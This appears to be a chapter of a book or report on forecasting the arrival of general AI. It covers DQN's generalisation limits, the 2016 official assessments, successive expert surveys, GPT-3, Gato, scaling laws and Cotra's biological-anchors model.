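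A trained network could also fail at the game it was trained on after a small change to that game. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested this with alternative versions that the original Atari programmers had built into the games. They trained DQN on the standard version for 50 million frames, then scored it on an altered version without further training. For comparison, they trained other networks from scratch on the altered version for the same number of frames.

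| Change to the game | Average score after training on the standard version | Average score after training on the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders: the protective shields slide from side to side | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders: the aliens are hidden until hit | 179.0 | 518.0 |
| Breakout: the bricks are hidden until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Freeway: the cars switch between two speeds | 15.8 | 29.9 |

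In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a road. "Go up and avoid the cars" works in every version, so if DQN had learned that rule, it should have done much better on the altered games. It had apparently learned responses that depended on details of the standard version. Farebrother and colleagues did not test people on the altered games, so the table compares networks only with other networks. They also found that a network could reuse some of its learning if they discouraged large weights during the original training. When it then practised the altered game, it learned considerably faster than a new network.

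Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) report a more dramatic failure in *Schema Networks*. When they moved the paddle in Breakout up by a few pixels, a network trained on the standard game averaged only 0.60 points. That result is harder to interpret because they give no score for the same network on the standard game and were promoting their own rival method.

### The official view in 2016

Two panels assessed the state of AI within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2016. One was a group of seventeen experts whom Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) had asked how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. In their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), they found no "general purpose" AI in existence and wrote that each application typically took years of specialised research and had to be built in its own way. They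 also thought that machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future.

The AI100 panel gave no date for AGI but was less cautious about narrow AI. It expected self-driving transport to become commonplace soon and suggested that traffic jams and parking problems might be obsolete by 2030.

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades". It defined general AI as a system whose behaviour appears at least as intelligent as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The system did not have to do physical work or cost less than a worker. The covering letter called such a system "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy.

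The council gave three main reasons. Decades of attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones had made little headway. Narrow AI was a collection of separate problems that each seemed to need its own methods, so there was no single solution to extend. The field also had a long record of excessive optimism, such as Simon's chess prediction, and that optimism encouraged people to mistake success at one task for progress towards general intelligence.

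The argument that general AI was far off because each narrow system needed its own method was already weaker than it looked. In 2013 DeepMind had used one method for seven Atari games without adjusting it for any of them. Games are an easy case, since they supply a score and can be replayed millions of times, and the trained networks were still narrow. But not every new application now required years of work by specialists. Past forecasts that proved too optimistic are good evidence against trusting a confident early date, but they cannot show how long the remaining work will take.

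The council's wording was also firmer than the evidence about expert opinion supported. In a footnote, the council reported expert dates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, forecasting a different milestone, had given it a 50% chance of being reached by 2040, only 24 years after the council's report.

### Who answered the surveys

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing.

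| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

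The well-known figure of 2040 matches the answer from people who had chosen to attend a conference on building AGI, and they supplied 42% of the replies. The other three groups expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) eight to ten years later. The medians also exclude those who answered "never". Only 4% gave that answer when asked when HLMI would be 50% likely, but 16.5% did when asked when it would be 90% likely.

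Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research might contribute most to HLMI, allowing several choices. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, although AlexNet had used all three in its victory a few months earlier. About a third chose methods not yet known. People who thought such a method might be needed had some reason to expect a long wait.

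Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers more systematically for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. In May and June 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences the previous year, and 352 (21%) replied. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was harder to meet because it required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

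To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's probabilities and averaged the curves. A few optimists can strongly affect the early part of such an average. If one person in five gives HLMI a 60% chance by some date and the other four give it no chance, the average is 12%.

### Forty-five years or 122

Some respondents received a question about full automation of labour instead of HLMI, which asked when people could build machines to do any occupation better and at lower cost than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138.

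High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation nearly coincide by definition, since occupations consist of tasks. Full automation might even come first, because it requires only that the machines could be built, whereas HLMI requires machines that can already do the work. Yet the forecast date for full automation was 77 years later than the one for HLMI.

Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But they all came from the same list of conference authors, so it is unlikely that those asked about occupations were so much more sceptical by chance. The wording must have changed the answers. "Every task" is abstract, while "occupation" may bring to mind particular jobs that seem hard to automate. Median forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher, which HLMI would include, ranged from 80 years among those who had studied in Europe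 to 124 among those who had studied in North America. People may also have thought about licences, customers and trade unions, even though the question asked only what machines could do.

People asked to give a year for each probability also put HLMI roughly 30% closer than people asked to give a probability for each year, according to a regression by Grace and colleagues. The results depended on how the answers were combined, too. For full automation, the median respondent put the 10% chance 50 years away, compared with 20 years in the averaged forecast.

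Many respondents seem to have made up a forecast on the spot, since a third said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI would arrive. The survey is still good evidence that machine-learning researchers generally did not expect general AI soon, because the 50% date was decades away under every version of the question. But it doesn't reliably point to any particular decade, because one wording gave 2061 and another gave 2138.

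Forecasts also varied widely with where respondents had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those who took theirs in North America put it 74 years away. Seniority and citation counts did not predict the answers, so the survey results can't easily be used to identify the better forecasters.

### The people who expected it sooner

A minority had long given earlier dates. Ray Kurzweil had predicted since 1999 that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing so well that judges take it for a person. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028. Both forecasts relied heavily on the growth of computing power. At a 2009 conference on AGI, the median estimate among 21 attendees was 2045 for a machine that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and 2030 for one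 that could pass a nine-year-old's school exams.

One of the most successful builders of narrow systems therefore had a co-founder who expected general AI within two decades. Most researchers drew a different conclusion from the same results. *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019, after AlphaGo's victory and AlphaZero. The year by which their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving had moved from 2062 to 2076.

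## One model for many tasks, and forecasts from computing power, 2018 to 2022

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council thought general AI was far off, partly because every narrow problem seemed to need its own method. Four years later, a single network trained only to predict the next word of a text could translate, answer trivia questions, add three-digit numbers and write passable news stories.

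### Predicting the next word

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of one, and English text averages about 0.7 words per token. Since 2018 most large language models have been transformers, a type of network in which each token can draw directly on every earlier token.

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". After the first five words, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 20%. Its error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make "Paris" more likely in that position. If the probability rose to 80%, the loss would fall to 0.22. Training repeats this for billions of tokens. Unlike the photographs AlexNet learned from, which people had to label, ordinary text needs no labels because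 it already contains the next word.

Almost any knowledge or skill can help with some prediction, even though predicting words sounds like a narrow task. Knowing geography helps a model finish the sentence about France. If a web page gives a sentence in English and then in French, a model that can translate will predict the French better. Completing "48 plus 76 is" requires addition, and predicting the last chapter of a detective story may require working out who did it. Nobody has to list these tasks in advance, and one network can attempt them all because their inputs and outputs are all text.

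Training on such text also avoids much of the catastrophic forgetting that had affected DeepMind's Atari networks, because a huge collection of text already mixes examples of many tasks.

Researchers call this first stage pretraining, and its result a pretrained model. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had about 100 million parameters, the usual term for weights, and still needed fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. Brown, Mann and colleagues point out in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and it produced a separate model for each task. GPT-2, from 2019, showed the potential of using one model for several tasks without updating it, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). But it was poor at most of them, and correctly answered only 4% of Natural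 Questions, a standard set of factual questions.

Without fine-tuning, the user states the task in the prompt, which is the text the model continues. A prompt might read "cheese: fromage, bread: pain, apple:". A model that has picked up the pattern will give "pomme" a high probability, so it translates the word by predicting what comes next, with no change to its weights.

### GPT-3 against specialised systems

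GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI pretrained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. Brown and colleagues tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the 2,048 tokens it could read at once, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). They compared its results with those of systems that other researchers had fine-tuned for each test.

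| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions: more detailed factual questions | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| SuperGLUE: average over eight language tests | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| WiC, one of the eight: does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 49.4 | 76.1 |

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive, because the fine-tuned system could look up documents while GPT-3 could use only information stored in its weights. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 was given 32 examples of each task and narrowly beat BERT-Large, an older model trained on 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system still scored far higher than both. On WiC, GPT-3 did no better than chance, however Brown and colleagues phrased the question.

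GPT-3 also scored 88.6% on a standard set of common-sense problems like Terry Winograd's sentences about the councilmen. Some of the sentences had appeared in its training text, though Brown and colleagues judged this made little difference. On a harder set it scored 77.7%, compared with 94% for people.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 could learn new tasks, using artificial puzzles such as recovering "inevitably" from "lyinevitab". GPT-3 solved 3.7% of these from an instruction alone and 37.9% after seeing examples. Such puzzles are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, so it seems to have learned something from the prompt, though Brown and colleagues could not be certain. It did not retain anything it learned this way after the prompt ended. Even with examples, it could almost never restore a word spelled backwards.

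GPT-3 had also been trained on 300 billion tokens before it was given the few examples in a prompt. A person reading four words a second, day and night, would need more than 1,600 years to get through that much text. GPT-3 therefore weakened the council's argument that each task needs its own method, at least for tasks in text, but left open whether such a system could learn as efficiently as a person.

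### Gato

DeepMind tried to extend the same approach beyond text. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers turned all of its data into tokens, so a button press became a whole number, an image became a row of small square patches, and the force at a robot's joint became one of 1,024 levels. Gato then predicted the next token, which in a game was the next button to press.

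Gato learned most of its 604 tasks by imitating other programs. DeepMind had trained specialist programs by reinforcement learning, recorded their attempts, and kept mainly the more successful ones. Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average person on 23 Atari games, whereas a network of the same design trained only on Atari did so on 44. Training one small network on all the tasks evidently made it less skilled. Reed and colleagues had kept the network small so that it could control a robot in real time.

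Gato's count of 604 tasks makes it seem more general than it was. More than 250 of the tasks were levels of one 3D simulator, and many others were Atari games. An obvious criticism is that the tasks shared little except a network. If learning one task does not help with another, a generalist model is only a convenient way to combine many narrow systems.

Reed and colleagues' own experiments largely support this criticism. The researchers removed four tasks from the training data, pretrained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of the rest, and fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations of one of the removed tasks.

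| Missing task | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | All the data worked best; images and text alone gave no benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | All the data worked slightly better than similar tasks alone; images and text alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in the 3D simulator | Other levels of the simulator were enough; images and text alone also helped |
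| Atari boxing | The network with no pretraining did best |

Training on one task could help Gato a lot with a similar one. Gato had only seen robots stack red blocks on blue ones. After 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch managed 0.5%. But Gato's earlier training made it worse at learning a boxing game, which would not happen to a person who had played other video games. Gato also could not learn a new task from demonstrations in its prompt, because they took up too many tokens to fit. It showed that one network could hold hundreds of skills at once, but not that those skills generally make the next one easier to learn.

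### Scaling laws

OpenAI had a good reason to expect that a model as large as GPT-3 would improve on GPT-2. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many transformers of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they grew. When there is plenty of data, the loss on new text is approximately

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

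where $N$ is the number of parameters, apart from those that only encode tokens and their positions. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95, so every doubling removes about 5% of what is left. The improvement is reliable but expensive. To halve the loss, one would need about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amount of data and of computation, and GPT-3 stayed close to the computation curve when OpenAI extended it by another factor of a hundred.

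Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training a transformer takes roughly $6ND$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter. Training GPT-3 therefore took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

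A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues favored size. With ten times the computation, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and trained it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, each to about 3.2 times as much for the same increase in computation.

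The disagreement came partly from the learning rate, which sets how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step and should shrink gradually towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and took the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. At that point the steps were still large, so the loss was higher than in a short run whose learning rate had shrunk by the end. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

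Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss by a formula with three parts. Their published constants were slightly wrong, because their fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a chart in the paper and fitted them again:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

In their fit, $E$ is 1.8172, $A$ is 482.01 with an exponent $a$ of 0.3478, and $B$ is 2085.43 with an exponent $b$ of 0.3658. $E$ is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because the next word can't always be guessed. The second part is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

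Take DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla as an example, since they used nearly the same amount of computation in different ways. The last column shows a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
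| Computation, as 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data, so trading some size for more text would have lowered it. Chinchilla's losses from limited size and limited data are nearly balanced. It has 20 training tokens for each parameter, close to the best ratio under the corrected formula, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, and with a quarter of Gopher's parameters it was also much cheaper to run. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio of 20 is a rule only for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of training computation. A company that expects millions of users may do better with a smaller model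 trained for longer.

These formulas are curves fitted to experiments, and nobody has derived them from a theory that guarantees they will continue to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats them as local descriptions, whose slopes can differ between kinds of experiment.

### Low error and new abilities

Scaling laws predict the average error over all tokens, but not which abilities a model will have. According to the formula, going from Gopher to Chinchilla lowers the loss by about 1.3%, which raises the typical probability given to the correct token from 13.5% to 13.9%. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. That was over seven points more than Gopher, a gain nobody could have calculated from the loss.

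The difficulty is clearer in arithmetic. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the same text, and the loss fell smoothly as the models got larger. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right, and less than 10% of the harder sums. The full GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition. It is unlikely to have memorised many of the answers, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test.

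Some of this jump may come from the scoring, which gave no credit for partly correct answers. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting all five digits of an answer right rises from 3% to 59%. A steady improvement can therefore look sudden. But people who use a model need the whole answer, so the sudden change is what matters to them.

A forecaster in 2020 could estimate the loss of a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3, but had no formula for predicting whether it could do a programmer's job. To forecast a date for general AI from computing power, the forecaster also needed a separate estimate of how much computation would be enough.

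### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. She defined TAI in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her model treats computation as the key bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. It first estimates how much computation would be needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford it.

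Cotra started from the human brain, which has perhaps $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each carries a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Her central estimate was that matching the brain would take $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because the network designs of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain's. From the usual ratio of computation to parameters, she inferred that such a model would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

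She then estimated the computation for training as

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

- $F$ is the computation the model uses per second when it runs at human speed, about $10^{16}$ FLOP.
- $H$ is the horizon length, the number of seconds of such activity that make up one piece of training data.
- $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of pieces of data needed, with $K$ and $\alpha$ taken from scaling experiments.

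The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts words gets a correction after every word, so its horizon is about a second. A model that learns to run a company might have to wait years for feedback on a decision. A commenter on her later revision gives the report's median amount of data as 22 trillion pieces. With that much data, a horizon of 30 seconds leads to about $7 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, and a horizon of three years to about $2 \times 10^{37}$.

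Cotra combined several such anchors. The lowest is the computation in one human lifetime. A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for 30 years, about a billion seconds, performs $10^{24}$ FLOP. She raised this figure a great deal because human inventions are usually much less efficient than their natural counterparts, and gave the result a weight of only 5%. The highest is the computation in all the nervous systems that evolved from the first animals with neurons to human beings. She multiplied $10^{16}$ seconds, about 300 million years, by $10^{25}$ FLOP per second for all the animals alive at any one time, which gives $10^{41}$ FLOP. For another anchor, she assumed that the model would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

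| Anchor | Approximate training computation, with 2020 methods |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

She put most weight on the brain-sized networks and kept 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low. She then estimated how much computation the largest project could buy in each future year. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the share of her estimates that such a project could afford by then.

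Better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets all make a training run more affordable. Suppose a run would take $10^{34}$ FLOP with the methods of 2020, about 30 billion times as much as GPT-3. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement roughly every two and a half years, which would cut it by a factor of about 4,000 by 2050. If the price of computation halved at the same rate, the cost would fall by another factor of 4,000. The run would then cost about 2,000 times as much as GPT-3, which a very large company or a government could probably afford.

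The full calculation gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports. Most of the uncertainty came from the very large differences between the anchors. The calculation also assumed that no outside event would halt normal progress in AI research.

### The revision to 2040

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved from about 2050 to 2040. The new figures were her personal probabilities, whereas the 2020 figures had come from the model, but she recalled that the two had been close in 2020.

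Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that automated most AI research would suffice. If people would need ten years to build an automated scientist, and automated AI developers made them ten times as fast, they would need only one year. A commenter objected that AI research also depends on computing power for experiments, which more researchers would not provide.

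*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives a second reason for an earlier date, which is that the first transformative models might not need to master new skills from little experience, the way people do. Cotra had thought they would. Training for that ability would have a long horizon, because each piece of data would be a whole episode of learning something difficult. She had since seen little evidence that such training had come to need less computing power, but she now thought the first transformative models might automate AI research using skills they already had from training. Her earlier date is therefore for a system that could lack the ability to learn new tasks, which most definitions of AGI require.

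She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a larger successor to GPT-3 would be enough, and considered that models had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters had predicted. Against this, she was surprised that companies had not found more profitable uses for language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later.

Cotra had followed Kaplan and colleagues in assuming that the data needed would grow as $P^{0.8}$, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows about as fast as $P$. For a brain-sized network, that meant far more data and a later date in her forecast. Commenters found this odd, because Hoffmann and colleagues had shown how to reach any given loss with less computing power, which should make AI arrive sooner. The result pushed her date back only because she had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain.

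### The anchors and later training runs

GPT-3's training took about a third of the $10^{24}$ FLOP in a human lifetime, and later models used far more than that total. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes' worth. Grok 4 did not make the economy grow ten times faster, so Cotra was evidently right not to take the lifetime figure at face value.

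Grok 4 was still far below the brain-sized networks in her model. To reach $10^{30}$ FLOP, a little under her estimate for a short horizon, developers would need 2,000 times as much computation. If the largest training runs grow fivefold every year, the time required is

$$\frac{\ln 2000}{\ln 5} \approx 4.7 \text{ years}$$

which leads to early 2030. On the same assumption, $10^{31}$ FLOP is 6.2 years beyond Grok 4 and $10^{38}$ is about 16. Fivefold growth is unlikely to last that long, because each further step costs so much more. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expected the growth of computation to start slowing after about four years.

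Counting only FLOP underestimates the progress, however, because Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, Grok 4's training was equivalent to four times as much computation with 2020 algorithms. Researchers had measured a halving every 16 months for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019. Cotra chose a slower rate because she thought progress was easier to make on one narrow benchmark than on a transformative system. A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether recent data suggested a halving every year. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement by a factor of 16, while halving every year reduces it by a factor of about 1,000, so this assumption can move the forecast by many years. Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they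 also use a lot of computation on each answer.

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors* credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and the importance of scale, but considers her date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Many people in the debate now give dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. This is good evidence that opinion has moved, but it cannot show that the 2050s are wrong, since transformative AI in her sense has not arrived.

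### Whether the anchors constrain the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He expected AI sooner and, according to Astral Codex Ten, had bet at even odds, though not entirely seriously, that it would come by 2030. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain does not constrain how much an AI system will need, because that depends on the algorithm, which nobody knows yet. For example, studying Kasparov's brain would not have revealed how many positions a second Deep Blue had to examine to beat him.

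Cotra's own model gives this objection some support. She uses the brain to set how much computation an AI system uses per second, but it gives her no fixed value for the horizon length, her largest uncertainty, which ranges from one second to several years, a factor of about 100 million. The response to Hoffmann and colleagues' result is also hard to defend if the aim is to predict what engineers will do, because engineers who find a cheaper method will use it.

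Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. But he replied on his blog, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the method is useful for setting limits. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so a search by engineers should not need more computation than evolution did. If the world will probably be able to afford much of the range of computation below that limit within this century, anyone confident that general AI is centuries away has to explain what else will delay it. Used this way, the anchors are evidence against very late dates, but Yudkowsky could still expect very early ones.

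The upper limit may be too low, because Cotra counted the computation in animals' nervous systems but not in the world around them. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that engineers who wanted to repeat evolution would also have to simulate an environment, which could take far more computation than running an Atari game. The limit holds only if a much simpler environment would be enough, or if engineers can find a shortcut that evolution lacked. Pretraining may be such a shortcut, since it starts from text that people have already written.

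## Expert surveys and forecasting panels, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Within a few months, two of the scientists who had done most to develop neural networks said they had misjudged how far away general AI was.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised the students behind AlexNet, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years off or more. His new guess, which he gave without much confidence, was 5 to 20 years, based on a comparison with the brain. The largest language models had perhaps a trillion connections, about a hundredth of the number in a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any one person. Hinton concluded that computers might have a better way of learning than the brain does. Cotra had assumed the opposite in her 2020 forecast. Hinton's comparison is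 weaker than it sounds, because language models also train on far more text than a person could read, and that alone could explain why they know more.

Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that ChatGPT and similar systems had led him to revise his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. He had thought it was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take between a few years and a few decades. Neither man based his new estimate on a formal model. Their change of mind is interesting mainly because a much larger group of researchers changed theirs at about the same time.

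### Four rounds of the same survey

Katja Grace and colleagues have repeated their 2016 survey three times with almost the same questions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) still means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour still means that they can do the same for every occupation.

| When researchers answered | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
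|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by only a year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although GPT-3 appeared in that period. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) dates the second round to the summer before ChatGPT's release, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates the third to October 2023, so the timing fits the idea that chatbots changed researchers' minds. In the third round, researchers also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports.

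The pool of respondents also changed. In 2016 and 2022, Grace and colleagues wrote to authors from two machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they added authors from three more conferences and a journal, which may account for some of the 13-year shift. The fourth round drew on the same six sources and moved the date another five years, which is harder to explain by a change in respondents.

AI Impacts published that fourth round in September 2026, 21 months after researchers answered. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 of the replies, after removing people it had invited by mistake. The forecast time until HLMI fell from 45 years in the first round to 18 in the fourth. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the time that passed between the two rounds.

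### Why the two dates still disagree

In every round, researchers put full automation decades after HLMI, though the two milestones should nearly coincide. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Portfolio reports that the team still cannot fully explain it.

Researchers' forecasts for mathematics also seem inconsistent with their forecasts for HLMI. They estimated when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which a foundation offers a million dollars. In 2023 they put this 27 years away, or 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In the December 2024 round the date was about 2054, yet researchers expected machines to do every task by 2042. "Every task" should include these problems, since mathematicians do sometimes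 solve them. Between the two rounds, the HLMI date also moved earlier while the mathematics date moved later.

Such answers make sense if people react to each question separately, since a famous problem that has gone unsolved for a century feels much harder than "every task".

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the statistical analysis adds its own uncertainty. Each respondent gives only three points on a probability curve, so analysts must use judgement both to fit the curves and to combine them.

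Suppose someone's last answer about full automation is a 20% chance within 50 years. The analyst must then extrapolate a curve to estimate when this person would put the chance at 50%. If the chance of arrival in any given year stays constant, the cumulative probability reaches 50% after about 155 years. If the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily, the cumulative probability reaches 50% after about 88 years. Both curves match the 20% answer exactly, so a date as remote as 2164 may depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

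In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. She defends them mainly as a record of what researchers believe, and points out that governments have to act on somebody's guess about the future anyway.

### Who answers

A response rate of 10% or 15% could bias the results if the people who reply differ from those who don't. AI Impacts tries to limit this by writing to each author individually, paying participants, and describing the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the last page, so few people can have quit partway out of annoyance. Low rates are normal for surveys of this size. The FAQ cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for those with more than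 20,000 invitations was about 10%.

Some people did refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were asked from the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. He was objecting to the questions on extinction, but people who refused for the same reason will also be missing from the HLMI forecasts, and they may well expect HLMI later than those who answered.

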